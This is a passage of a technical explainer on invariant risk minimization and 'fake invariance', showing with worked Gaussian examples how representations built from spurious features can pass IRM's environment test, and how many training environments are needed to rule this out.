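# Fake invariance: when an invariant-feature learner passes its environment tests while relying on spurious features

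## What is an invariant-feature learner, and when is its invariance fake?

An invariant-feature learner is a machine-learning method that trains on data from several sources and keeps only the input features whose relation to the label is the same in every source. The aim is a model that still works on data from a new source. The invariance is fake when a kept feature relates to the label in the same way, exactly or nearly, across the training sources only because of which sources the training set happens to contain. In a new source the relation changes and the predictions go wrong. Most of the theory concerns invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method from 2019.

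### Why data from several sources might help

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) motivate their method with a thought experiment about classifying photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. A neural network can reach a low training error by labeling green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), can be expected to produce such a rule because it pools all the data and minimizes the average loss. In the pooled data, the background is easy to learn and predicts the label well, and the average loss does not penalize relying on it.

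Suppose we know which country each photograph came from, and pasture appears behind 80% of the cows in one country and 90% in another. Pasture is strongly associated with cows in both countries, but not equally, while the animal's shape identifies a cow equally well in both. A method that compares the two countries can in principle use this difference to discard the background. The common practice of pooling and shuffling the pictures destroys the record of origin that this comparison needs.

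The sources have to differ. Two random halves of one large data set follow the same distribution, so comparing them is useless. Researchers who apply IRM still have to make sure that their sources differ. For example, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classification, varies the strength of the spurious correlation across its training sets.

### Environments, features and representations

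An environment $e$ is one source or condition of data collection, with its own joint distribution of inputs $X^e$ and labels $Y^e$. The risk $R^e(f)$ is the expected loss of a predictor $f$ in that environment. Training uses $E$ environments, which form the set $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$, and these belong to a much larger set $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ of environments that could occur. Out-of-distribution generalization means predicting well in environments that were absent from training. Arjovsky and colleagues make this precise as a worst case, the quantity to minimize being

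$$R^{OOD}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{all}}R^e(f).$$

No method could do this if everything could change, so the theory assumes that something stays fixed. An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every possible environment. The vector of invariant features is $z_c$, with $d_c$ dimensions. A spurious feature has a relation to the label that can change between environments, and the vector of spurious features is $z_s$, with $d_s$ dimensions. The word "spurious" is slightly imprecise. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) uses "environmental" instead, because a feature that the label causes has a genuine correlation with the label, even if that correlation varies.

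A small regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues has exactly such a feature. A variable $X_1$ causes the target $Y$, and $Y$ causes a second variable $X_2$:

$$X_1\leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

There are two training environments, with $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing $Y$ on $X_2$ gives $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$, which is about 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. So $X_1$ is invariant and $X_2$ is spurious, but the only sign of this is the small change in $X_2$'s coefficient. $X_2$ also predicts $Y$ much better on the training data, with a mean squared error of about 1, compared with 10 or 20 for $X_1$. ERM therefore puts most of its weight on $X_2$, and its predictions would be badly wrong in an environment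 where someone fixes $X_2$ at a million.

Images and text do not come with their features in labelled columns, so the method has to extract them. A representation $\Phi$ maps an input to features, and a final classifier $w$ maps those features to a prediction, so the whole predictor is $w\circ\Phi$. The environment test checks whether a single $w$ on top of $\Phi$ is optimal in every training environment.

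### IRM and its relatives

IRM minimizes the training loss subject to the environment test:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R^e(w\circ\Phi)=\min_{v}R^e(v\circ\Phi)\ \text{ in every training environment } e,$$

where $v$ ranges over all the classifiers that could take the place of $w$.

The learner needs both the loss and the constraint. Without the constraint it is ERM, and with only the constraint it could pass the test using a worthless representation that maps every input to the same value.

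For the squared loss, and for the logistic loss with labels $\pm1$, the test has a more intuitive form. Arjovsky and colleagues state it, and Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, give a proof. When $w$ may be any function, $\Phi$ passes if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e\mid\Phi(X^e)=h]=\mathbb{E}[Y^{e'}\mid\Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

for every two training environments $e$ and $e'$ and every value $h$ that occurs in both. The reason is short. Under squared loss the best prediction for inputs with $\Phi(X)=h$ is the mean of $Y$ among them. Under logistic loss it is the log-odds, which for two labels is a function of that mean. One classifier can be best in two environments only if the means agree. The proviso about $h$ matters, because the condition is empty wherever the environments produce no common values.

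The constrained problem is hard to solve directly, since checking a single candidate $\Phi$ already means solving a further minimization for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1, in which $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself and the classifier is a scalar $w$ fixed at 1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}}R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2.$$

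The gradient measures whether scaling all the predictions up or down would lower the loss in environment $e$. The penalty is zero if rescaling would not lower the loss in any environment. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss. This test is weaker than the full one, which compares $w$ with every other function, and Kamath and colleagues found simple cases in which the wrong predictor passes the weaker test.

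Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) drops the classifier $w$ and looks at the risks alone. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), by David Krueger and colleagues, defines it for $m$ training environments as

$$\min_f\ \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\{R^1(f),\dots,R^m(f)\}\big)+\sum_{e=1}^{m}R^e(f).$$

A predictor that relies on a spurious feature tends to do better where the feature is more reliable, so its risks are unequal, and a large $\beta$ penalizes that inequality heavily. The method requires the task to be about equally hard in every environment. In the regression problem above, the correct predictor has a squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so equal risks would be the wrong target. Krueger and colleagues report that V-REx performs poorly in such problems, where IRM succeeds.

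Invariant rationalization (InvRat) comes from work on explaining text classifiers. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, wanted to pick out the words in a beer review that justify its score for smell, without also picking up remarks on taste, which tend to go with a good smell. In terms of a general representation, their objective is

$$\max_{\Phi}\ I(Y;\Phi(X))\quad\text{subject to}\quad Y\perp e\mid\Phi(X).$$

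Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The constraint treats $e$ as a random variable and requires that the environment carry no further information about the label once $\Phi(X)$ is known. In practice, Chang and colleagues train two predictors on the selected words, give one of them the identity of the environment as well, and penalize any advantage it gains. For a label with two values, the constraint is equivalent to the equality of means above. For other labels it is stricter, because the whole distribution of $Y$ given $\Phi(X)$ must be the same in every environment.

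### A case where IRM works

The usual demonstration is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, and each digit is red or green, with a colour that usually matches its label. Kamath and colleagues simplify this to two input bits and a label $Y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The digit bit $X_1$ disagrees with $Y$ 25% of the time in every environment. The colour bit $X_2$ disagrees with $Y$ 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other.

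The mean of $Y$ given $X_1=1$ is 0.5 in both environments, so the digit passes the environment test. Colour fails because the mean given $X_2=1$ is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. The two bits together also fail, since the mean given $X_1=X_2=1$ is 0.93 in the first and 0.85 in the second. IRM's solution is the predictor $0.5\,X_1$. ERM's solution uses both bits and follows colour whenever they disagree.

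The test environment reverses the colours, so colour predicts the wrong label 90% of the time. The table gives the squared loss, which Kamath and colleagues define as half the squared error. The figures in the last column are theirs, and those in the training columns can be calculated from the same predictors.

| Predictor | Training, colour wrong 10% | Training, colour wrong 20% | Test, colour wrong 90% |
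|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| IRM | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Constant zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

IRM's stability comes with a training loss well above ERM's, and ERM ends up far worse than a predictor that always outputs zero. V-REx relies on differences between training risks, and the table shows that ERM's two training risks differ by only 0.10. As a result, $\beta$ has to exceed about 120 before the V-REx objective is lower for the IRM predictor than for the ERM one.

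Neural networks behaved similarly on the coloured images themselves. In the 2019 experiments, ERM's accuracy was 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test environment, while IRMv1's was 70.8% and 66.9%. A model that used the digit perfectly and ignored colour would score 75% in both. Gains like this have been hard to repeat elsewhere. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) note in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that penalty-based versions of IRM often fail to beat well-tuned ERM.

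Lopez-Paz (2026), who helped develop IRM, still advocates the principle and extends it to language models in *Against All Likelihood*, arguing that a statement's stability across contexts is a better guide to its truth than its probability under the training data. He grants that the evidence for IRM over ERM "was limited". He suggests having a language model answer a question from several perspectives and keep what the answers share.

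### When the invariance is fake

Colored MNIST is an easy case, with one spurious feature whose reliability differs between the two training environments. However, the environment test covers only $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$, while the goal concerns $\mathcal{E}_{all}$. A representation $\Phi$ has fake invariance when the mean of $Y$ given $\Phi(X)$ agrees, exactly or nearly, across all the training environments, but $\Phi$ depends on spurious features and the agreement breaks in some other environment. A constant representation can be useless without being fake. With only one training environment, the test excludes no representation because there is nothing to compare.

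Adding a third bit produces the simplest form of the failure. Suppose each image has a stamp in the corner that disagrees with the label 10% of the time in both training environments. The mean of $Y$ given the digit and the stamp is then the same in both, so the pair passes the environment test exactly. Its training loss is 0.161, against 0.375 for the digit alone, so it also scores better on the IRM objective. In a new environment where the stamp is wrong 90% of the time, its loss is 1.18, higher than any loss in the table. More data of the same kind would not help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves for a Gaussian model that when the spurious shift is identical in all environments, no sample size is enough to identify the invariant features.

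A learner's invariance can be fake even if the designer makes sure every spurious feature varies. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that a combination of spurious features can stay constant across a few environments even while each feature in it changes.

ERM also relies on spurious features, but it isn't designed to be invariant, and its reliance can be detected in the training data. In the two-bit problem, ERM predicts 0.89 when both bits are 1, while the true mean is 0.93 in one environment and 0.85 in the other. Splitting the data by environment reveals the mismatch. The same check finds no mismatch for the digit and the stamp, and it would find none in fresh samples from the training environments either. So a fake-invariant model fails after passing the check meant to certify it, and its lower training loss makes it look like the better solution.

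### The names

When Arjovsky and colleagues introduced IRM, they asked when invariance across the training environments implies invariance across all environments. They answered this for linear models with sufficiently diverse environments, but left open whether some non-invariant predictors could do well on both parts of the practical objective. Rosenfeld and colleagues first proved that this failure can occur in classification, though they didn't name it. They showed that, with too few environments, a predictor built only from spurious features can satisfy the IRM constraint and have a lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor, which is the best classifier that uses all the invariant features and nothing else.

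The names for this problem came from researchers trying to fix it. Li, Shen and colleagues (2021) use the term "pseudo-invariant features" in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*. Their possible example is the fur colour of bears, where the truly invariant feature is the bear's outline. In *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) call features "spurious invariant features" if they are invariant across all the training environments but change in the unseen one. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) use the term "fake invariance" in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Fake OOD Invariance*, where OOD stands for out-of-distribution.

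Chen and colleagues attach two conditions to the name. First, the label is independent of the environment given the invariant features together with some function of the spurious ones. Second, the label is not independent of the environment given that function alone. The second condition has to refer to the full range of environments. If it covered only the training environments, it would exclude the case that Rosenfeld and colleagues proved can occur, in which features made from spurious ones alone pass the test.

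Usage varies. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) applies "pseudo-invariant" to components of a representation that are independent of both the environment and the label. These components add noise, but they have no correlation with the label that a new environment could reverse.

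## How can a representation use spurious features and still pass the test exactly?

The stamp in the corner of the image passed the environment test because its reliability never varied during training. A weighted sum of features that do vary can also pass exactly, because the changes in the individual features can cancel out. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved this in a Gaussian model simple enough to work through by hand.

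### The Gaussian model

The label $y$ is $+1$ with probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise, and $\eta$ is the same in every environment. Given the label, the invariant and spurious features are independent Gaussian vectors:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_s\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment $e$. If a spurious feature has a large positive entry in $\mu_e$, high values of that feature go with the label $+1$ in that environment. A negative entry reverses the correlation.

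The learner observes $z_c$ and $z_s$ only through an input $x=f(z_c,z_s)$, where $f$ is one-to-one, so the features can be recovered from $x$. Because $f$ and the representation $\Phi$ are both linear here, $\Phi$ can output any weighted sums of the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues also assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure is due to the objective and not to sampling error.

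Some of the assumptions are only for convenience. The means for the two labels are opposites to simplify the algebra. In the model, the label produces the features, but the log-odds of $y$ are linear in $z_c$, so the model is equally compatible with $z_c$ influencing the label through a fixed logistic regression. The two-valued label and the additive Gaussian noise are more restrictive, and *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) analyzes a linear model without them.

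### How the weight can stay the same

Take a single feature $u$ that, given the label, is Gaussian with mean $ya$ and variance $\tau^2$. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of the label:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid u)}{P(y=-1\mid u)}=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}+\frac{(u+a)^2-(u-a)^2}{2\tau^2}=\beta_0+\frac{2a}{\tau^2}\,u,$$

where $\beta_0=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. The $u^2$ terms cancel because the variance is the same for both labels. So the best classifier is linear, and the optimal weight on a Gaussian feature is twice its mean divided by its variance. For the invariant features the weight vector is $2\mu_c/\sigma_c^2$, which together with the intercept $\beta_0$ gives the optimal invariant predictor.

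This weight depends only on the ratio of mean to variance. Suppose a new environment doubles both. Then $u$ predicts the label better, because its mean is larger relative to its standard deviation. But the optimal weight stays the same, so the environment test would not detect the change.

A single spurious feature would need luck for its mean and variance to change in proportion. A weighted sum of several features can be chosen to have this property. Let $p$ be a vector of length 1 and consider the sum $p\cdot z_s$. Given the label, it is Gaussian with mean $y\,p\cdot\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, so its optimal weight in environment $e$ is $2\,p\cdot\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$. The weight is the same everywhere if, for some number $m$,

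$$p\cdot\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,m\quad\text{in every training environment } e.$$

The optimal weight is then $2m$ in all of them, and the probability of a positive label is the same function of $u=p\cdot z_s$ in all of them:

$$P(y=1\mid u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_0-2mu}}.$$

The whole function is the same in every environment, so $p\cdot z_s$ passes the strict form of the test, which allows any final classifier, not just a linear one.

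It remains to show that such a $p$ exists. The condition is a set of $E$ linear equations, one for each environment, in the $d_s$ components of $p$. Let $M$ be the matrix whose rows are the means $\mu_e$, and let $v$ be the vector of variances $\sigma_e^2$. Leaving the length of $p$ aside for a moment, the task is to solve $Mq=v$. If the means are linearly independent, which is possible only when $E\le d_s$, there is a solution for any variances at all. With $E=d_s$ there is exactly one. With fewer environments there are infinitely many, and the shortest is

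$$q=M^{\top}(MM^{\top})^{-1}v,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p=\frac{q}{\|q\|},\quad m=\frac{1}{\|q\|}.$$

The shortest $q$ gives the largest $m$, and so the fake feature most informative about the label. Rosenfeld and colleagues state this result as Lemma C.1: exactly one unit vector $p$ attains the largest possible $m$.

A suitable $p$ exists for almost any collection of up to $d_s$ environments, because $d_s$ or fewer means drawn from any continuous distribution are linearly independent with probability 1. With more than $d_s$ environments, there are more equations than unknowns, and no solution exists except in special cases.

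When $E<d_s$, the representation can also include directions perpendicular to all the training means. Sums along those directions are pure noise during training, so their optimal weight is zero in every environment and including them doesn't affect whether the representation passes the test. Together with $p$, these $d_s-E$ directions give the representation $d_s+1-E$ spurious dimensions, the number in the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues. This count somewhat overstates the damage, because only $p$ affects the predictions.

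### A worked example

Let there be two spurious features, two training environments and equally common labels, so that $\beta_0=0$:

$$\mu_1=(2,0),\ \sigma_1^2=1;\qquad \mu_2=(1,2),\ \sigma_2^2=2.$$

Neither feature passes the test alone, because its optimal weight changes between environments 1 and 2, from 4 to 1 for the first feature and from 0 to 2 for the second. A representation that keeps both features fails too, because the optimal weight vector changes from $(4,0)$ to $(1,2)$.

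We find the fake direction by solving $2q_1=1$ and $q_1+2q_2=2$, which gives $q=(0.5,\,0.75)$, with length $\sqrt{0.8125}\approx0.901$. Dividing by the length gives $p\approx(0.555,\,0.832)$ and $m\approx1.109$. For a positive label, $p\cdot z_s$ then has mean 1.109 and variance 1 in environment 1, and mean 2.219 and variance 2 in environment 2. Twice the mean divided by the variance is 2.219 in both, so if $p\cdot z_s$ equals 1, for example, the label is positive with probability 0.902 in either environment.

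With equally common labels, the best classifier takes the sign of $p\cdot z_s$. Its accuracy is $F(\text{mean}/\text{standard deviation})$, where $F$ is the standard normal distribution function. That is $F(1.109)=86.6\%$ in environment 1 and $F(1.569)=94.2\%$ in environment 2. An invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1 gives $F(1)=84.1\%$ in both, so a learner relying only on $p\cdot z_s$ would have higher training accuracy than one relying only on the invariant feature.

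If we reverse the spurious means from $\mu_e$ to $-\mu_e$ but keep the variances, the optimal weight on $p\cdot z_s$ becomes $-2.219$, so the learned classifier has the wrong sign. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) uses such test environments, one for each training environment, as a difficult case. The table also includes a predictor that uses both the invariant feature and $p\cdot z_s$.

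| Features used | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 1, reversed | Environment 2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| $p\cdot z_s$ | 86.6% | 94.2% | 13.4% | 5.8% |
| Both | 93.2% | 96.9% | 43.9% | 21.6% |

Passing the test lowers training accuracy. A classifier that could use the spurious features differently in each environment would reach 97.7% accuracy in environment 1 and 94.3% in environment 2 without any invariant feature. By comparison, a classifier that uses only the single direction $p$ is about eleven percentage points less accurate in environment 1 and almost as accurate in environment 2.

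The invariance in this example is also limited. In an environment with spurious mean $(a,b)$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the weight 2.219 is optimal only if $2a+3b=4\sigma^2$. Both training environments satisfy this equation by the choice of $p$, but an arbitrary new one almost certainly will not. With mean $(1,1)$ and variance 1, for example, the optimal weight is 2.77. The accuracy of $p\cdot z_s$ in that environment is still 91.7%, so broken invariance is not always harmful. It is harmful when $p\cdot\mu_e$ shrinks towards zero or changes sign, and neither change can be predicted from the training data.

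### Why IRM prefers the fake solution

A representation that uses spurious features and still passes the test is a more serious problem because the IRM objective favors it over the optimal invariant predictor.

Since the invariant and spurious features are independent given the label, their contributions to the log-odds add up. A representation that outputs both $z_c$ and $p\cdot z_s$ has log-odds

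$$\frac{2\mu_c}{\sigma_c^2}\cdot z_c+2m\,(p\cdot z_s)+\beta_0$$

in every training environment. One classifier is therefore optimal in all of them, and the representation satisfies the IRM constraint. It contains everything that the optimal invariant predictor uses, along with an extra feature that is informative about the label.

This extra information must reduce the loss. The combined classifier gives the correct probability of each label given its features, and no other function of those features has a lower expected logistic loss. Dropping $p\cdot z_s$ changes the predicted probability for almost every input, so the loss rises. The error rate also rises, because $p\cdot z_s$ is sometimes large enough to change the decision that $z_c$ alone would give, and these changes are right more often than wrong.

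So both predictors satisfy the constraint, and the fake one has the lower loss. In the slides for their conference talk, Rosenfeld and colleagues label it the "preferable solution". It isn't necessarily the exact minimum of the IRM objective, since another mixture of invariant and spurious features may have a still lower loss. But any minimizer must have a loss at least as low, which no predictor restricted to invariant features can achieve. Every minimizer therefore uses spurious features, so better optimization would not solve the problem.

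Rosenfeld and colleagues do show that the optimal invariant predictor is a stationary point of the IRM objective, meaning that small changes to it have no first-order effect. A gradient method that started there could stay there. They rightly call this result misleading, because a stationary point need not be a minimum, and here another solution scores better.

### Predictors with no invariant features

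One might still hope that the fake feature makes only a small difference, leaving the IRM solution close to the optimal invariant predictor. Theorem 5.3 in Rosenfeld and colleagues shows that there is no general guarantee of this. Suppose that $E\le d_s$ and the spurious means are linearly independent. Then there is a predictor that uses only spurious features, passes the environment test exactly, and has a lower error rate than the optimal invariant predictor in every training environment where

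$$\sigma_e m>\frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\,\sigma_e m\,\frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c}\ \ge\ |\beta_0|.$$

The predictor is $p\cdot z_s$ with weight $2m$ and intercept $\beta_0$. The first condition compares two signal-to-noise ratios, each a mean divided by a standard deviation. The left side is the ratio for the fake feature, and the right side is the ratio for the best combination of invariant features. In the worked example, the left side is 1.109 in one environment and 1.569 in the other, and the right side is 1, so the condition holds in both. When the labels are equally common, the error rates are $F(-\sigma_e m)$ for the fake feature and $F(-\|\mu_c\|/\sigma_c)$ for the invariant features, and only the first condition matters.

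Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the second condition, which deals with unequal label frequencies, as effectively trivial. In environment 1 of the example, it holds unless one label makes up more than about 90% of the data. The theorem's conclusion doesn't really depend on it, either. Rescaling the more informative feature and adding noise would give it the same distribution as the less informative one, and adding noise cannot lower the best achievable error rate or logistic loss.

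IRM would not select the purely spurious predictor at its optimum, because adding $z_c$ preserves the invariance and lowers the loss further. In the example, the combined predictor is more accurate after the reversal, at 43.9% and 21.6% instead of 13.4% and 5.8%. But by the theorem, if the first condition holds in all the training environments, the objective still ranks a predictor that ignores every stable feature above the one IRM was designed to find.

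How often the first condition holds depends on the size of $m$, which depends on how the training means are arranged. Rosenfeld and colleagues found this hard to work out analytically, so they ran simulations. For each $d_s$, they drew a shared vector $b$ from $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ and each environment's mean from $\mathcal{N}(b,4I)$, with the same variance in every environment. They computed $\sigma_e m$ over 20 runs and compared it with $\sqrt{d_c}$, which is roughly the invariant signal-to-noise ratio if the invariant parameters come from a standard Gaussian.

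With a variance of 1, $\sigma_e m$ closely followed $\sqrt{d_s-E}$, so it fell below $\sqrt{d_c}$ at about $d_s-d_c$ environments. For a general variance, the crossover was near $d_s-\sigma_e^2d_c$. With 100 spurious features, 10 invariant ones and a variance of 1, the purely spurious predictor would keep its advantage up to about 90 training environments.

A geometric argument explains the pattern. When the variances are equal, $p\cdot\mu_e$ has to be the same in every environment, so $p$ must be perpendicular to every difference between two means. The $E$ means have $E-1$ independent differences, which leaves $d_s-E+1$ dimensions in which all the means agree. With a variance of 1, $m$ is the length of their common part in those dimensions. Its expected square is

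$$\Big(1+\frac{4}{E}\Big)(d_s-E+1),$$

where the 1 comes from the shared vector $b$ and the $4/E$ is what averaging leaves of the separate variation. When $E$ is large, this is close to $d_s-E$.

The result also depends on the shared vector $b$. Without it, the first factor would be only $4/E$, and the crossover for 100 spurious and 10 invariant features would come at about 29 environments instead of 90. Purely spurious predictors are thus most competitive when the spurious correlations have a component in common across environments. This is plausible, since pasture may appear behind cows more often than behind camels in every country where the photographs were taken. Even past the crossover, IRM does not recover the optimal invariant predictor as long as $E\le d_s$, because combining $p\cdot z_s$ with the invariant features still gives a lower loss.

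### Beyond this model

The derivation of $p$ used the assumption that the spurious noise has the same variance in every direction. This made the equations linear. *Iterative Feature Matching* drops the assumption and allows the spurious features in each environment to have any positive-definite covariance matrix $\Sigma_e$. For a vector $r$, the sum $r\cdot z_s$ then has mean $y\,r\cdot\mu_e$ and variance $r^{\top}\Sigma_e r$. If

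$$r^{\top}\Sigma_e r=r\cdot\mu_e$$

in every training environment, the optimal weight is 2 everywhere. The paper proves that a nonzero $r$ with this property exists whenever $E\le d_s$ and the means are linearly independent.

The worked example shows the proof geometrically. Each environment's equation describes a circle through the origin. Environment 1's circle has center $(1,0)$ and radius 1, and environment 2's has center $(0.25,\,0.5)$ and radius 0.559. At the origin, each circle runs perpendicular to its environment's mean. The two means point in different directions, so the circles cross there instead of just touching. Two circles that cross once must cross again, and these do so at $(0.615,\,0.923)$, which is $m$ times the vector $p$ found earlier.

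With general covariances and more dimensions, the circles become ellipsoids that still pass through the origin. A result from differential topology implies that, for almost all covariance matrices, $d_s$ such ellipsoids in $d_s$ dimensions meet in an even number of points. The origin is one of these points, so there is at least one more. A limiting argument covers the exceptional matrices.

The cancellation can also occur when the label is a number rather than one of two values, as in the linear model of *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*. In that model, the spurious features $z_s$ equal $\mu_e y$ plus noise of variance 1. If $p\cdot\mu_e$ is the same in all the training environments, then so is the relation between $p\cdot z_s$ and the label. The paper calls subspaces that appear nearly invariant "confusers", and notes that environments with too little diversity can create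 many of them.

V-REx compares risks instead of classifiers, so it would penalize the direction $p$ in the worked example, because its accuracy differs between the two environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this penalty by solving $p\cdot\mu_e=\sigma_e m$ instead, which gives a purely spurious predictor with equal error rates across environments.

The training data may still contain enough information to expose the fake feature. In the worked example, the distribution of $p\cdot z_s$ given a positive label has mean 1.109 and variance 1 in one environment, and mean 2.219 and variance 2 in the other. The invariant feature has the same distribution given the label in both. The environment test does not detect this difference because it checks only the distribution of the label given the features. In *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Si and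 colleagues (2022) use the difference in a method that compares covariances, and they show that two environments with different spurious variances are enough to find the optimal invariant predictor in this model. If all the variances are equal, however, $p\cdot z_s$ has the same distribution given the label in every training environment, so comparing distributions does not expose the fake feature either.

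## How many training environments are needed, and how different must they be?

The fake direction $p$ must satisfy one linear equation per training environment, so enough environments should leave no solution. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRM needs more environments than there are spurious features, though their exact count is slightly too low in some cases. Methods that compare more than IRM's test does can work with far fewer environments, but they need stronger assumptions.

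### The threshold

Theorem 5.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues shows that, in the linear Gaussian model, the outcome depends on whether the number of training environments $E$ exceeds the number of spurious dimensions $d_s$. If $E\le d_s$ and the spurious means are linearly independent, IRM selects the fake solution built from $p\cdot z_s$. If $E>d_s$ and the environments satisfy two non-degeneracy conditions, every representation that passes the environment tests with a non-zero classifier uses only invariant features. That classifier is then optimal in every possible environment.

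The first condition is that the spurious means lie in general position. If we write one mean as a combination of $d_s$ others, $\mu_e=\sum_i\alpha_i\mu_i$, the coefficients must not add up to 1. With two spurious features, this means that no three of the means lie on a line. The second condition concerns the variances. The ratio

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2-\sum_i\alpha_i\sigma_i^2}{1-\sum_i\alpha_i}$$

must differ between at least two environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues call both conditions mild, since they expect environments with randomly chosen parameters to satisfy them with probability 1.

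General position comes from the 2019 paper that introduced IRM, which also gave a count of the environments needed. Suppose the input has $d$ dimensions and the representation has rank $k$, meaning that it outputs $k$ independent features. Then, as Rosenfeld and colleagues summarize the result, roughly $d-k+d/k$ non-degenerate environments ensure that a classifier optimal in all of them is optimal everywhere. If the input contains only the $d_c+d_s$ features and the representation outputs exactly the invariant ones, this requires $E>d_s+d_s/d_c$. With three invariant and six spurious features, that is more than eight environments, compared with more than six in Theorem 5.1. For images, the older result requires far more environments, because $d$ is then the number of pixels. The requirement also depends on the rank of the learned representation, which the IRM objective does not control, and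 the result leaves open what happens with fewer environments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their threshold on simulated data with $d_c=3$ and $d_s=6$. They chose the parameters so that the invariant features gave 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious features allowed 99.8% on data from the training distribution. IRM therefore had to give up almost perfect training accuracy to succeed. They ran IRM five times, with new spurious parameters each time, and tested the resulting predictors on unseen environments and on the same environments with the spurious means negated.

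With up to six environments, IRM essentially matched ERM. Both did well on the unseen environments and failed badly after the negation. With more than six, IRM did much better after the negation and behaved like the optimal invariant predictor. In some runs with exactly six environments, it found the invariant solution, although by the theorem a better-scoring fake solution exists there. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the fake solution is a single point when $E=d_s$, and that the optimizer may have missed it.

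The experiment agrees with the theorem, but IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the researchers carefully tuned the penalty weight and the learning rate. They expect real problems to fall below the threshold, because complex data usually have far more spurious features than training environments.

### One environment above the threshold

A short calculation shows that the second non-degeneracy condition can never hold when $E=d_s+1$, the smallest number of environments the theorem is meant to cover.

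With $d_s+1$ means in general position, there is only one linear relation among them, up to scale. Write it as $\sum_i c_i\mu_i=0$. General position implies that the $c_i$ do not add up to zero. Solving for a particular mean $\mu_e$ gives $\alpha_i=-c_i/c_e$, and substituting this into the ratio gives

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

The $c_e$ cancels, so the ratio is the same for every environment. The theorem's proof therefore does not cover this case, and we have to check separately whether its conclusion still holds.

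Apart from the intercept, the prediction of any linear model is a single weighted sum $u=a\cdot z_c+b\cdot z_s$. If the classifier is optimal in every environment, the optimal weight on $u$ is 1 in every environment. This weight is twice the mean divided by the variance, so

$$2\,(a\cdot\mu_c+b\cdot\mu_e)=\|a\|^2\sigma_c^2+\|b\|^2\sigma_e^2.$$

If the prediction uses spurious features, $b$ is not zero and we can rearrange this as

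$$\sigma_e^2=r+g\cdot\mu_e,\qquad g=\frac{2b}{\|b\|^2},\qquad r=\frac{2a\cdot\mu_c-\|a\|^2\sigma_c^2}{\|b\|^2}.$$

Spurious features can therefore enter the prediction only if the spurious variances are a linear function of the spurious means, with intercept $r$ and a non-zero slope $g$. With up to $d_s$ linearly independent means, such a function exists with zero intercept and gives the direction $p$. With $d_s+1$ means in general position, exactly one linear function fits all the variances, and its intercept is usually non-zero. The weight on the invariant features can provide that intercept if those features are strong enough.

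For a concrete case, add a third environment to the earlier worked example:

$$\mu_1=(2,0),\ \sigma_1^2=1;\qquad \mu_2=(1,2),\ \sigma_2^2=2;\qquad \mu_3=(0,1),\ \sigma_3^2=1.$$

The three means do not lie on a line, and the only relation among them is $\mu_2=\tfrac12\mu_1+2\mu_3$. The ratio is $\tfrac13$ whichever mean we solve for. The linear function through the variances has $r=\tfrac13$ and $g=(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$, so $b=2g/\|g\|^2=(1.2,\,2.4)$.

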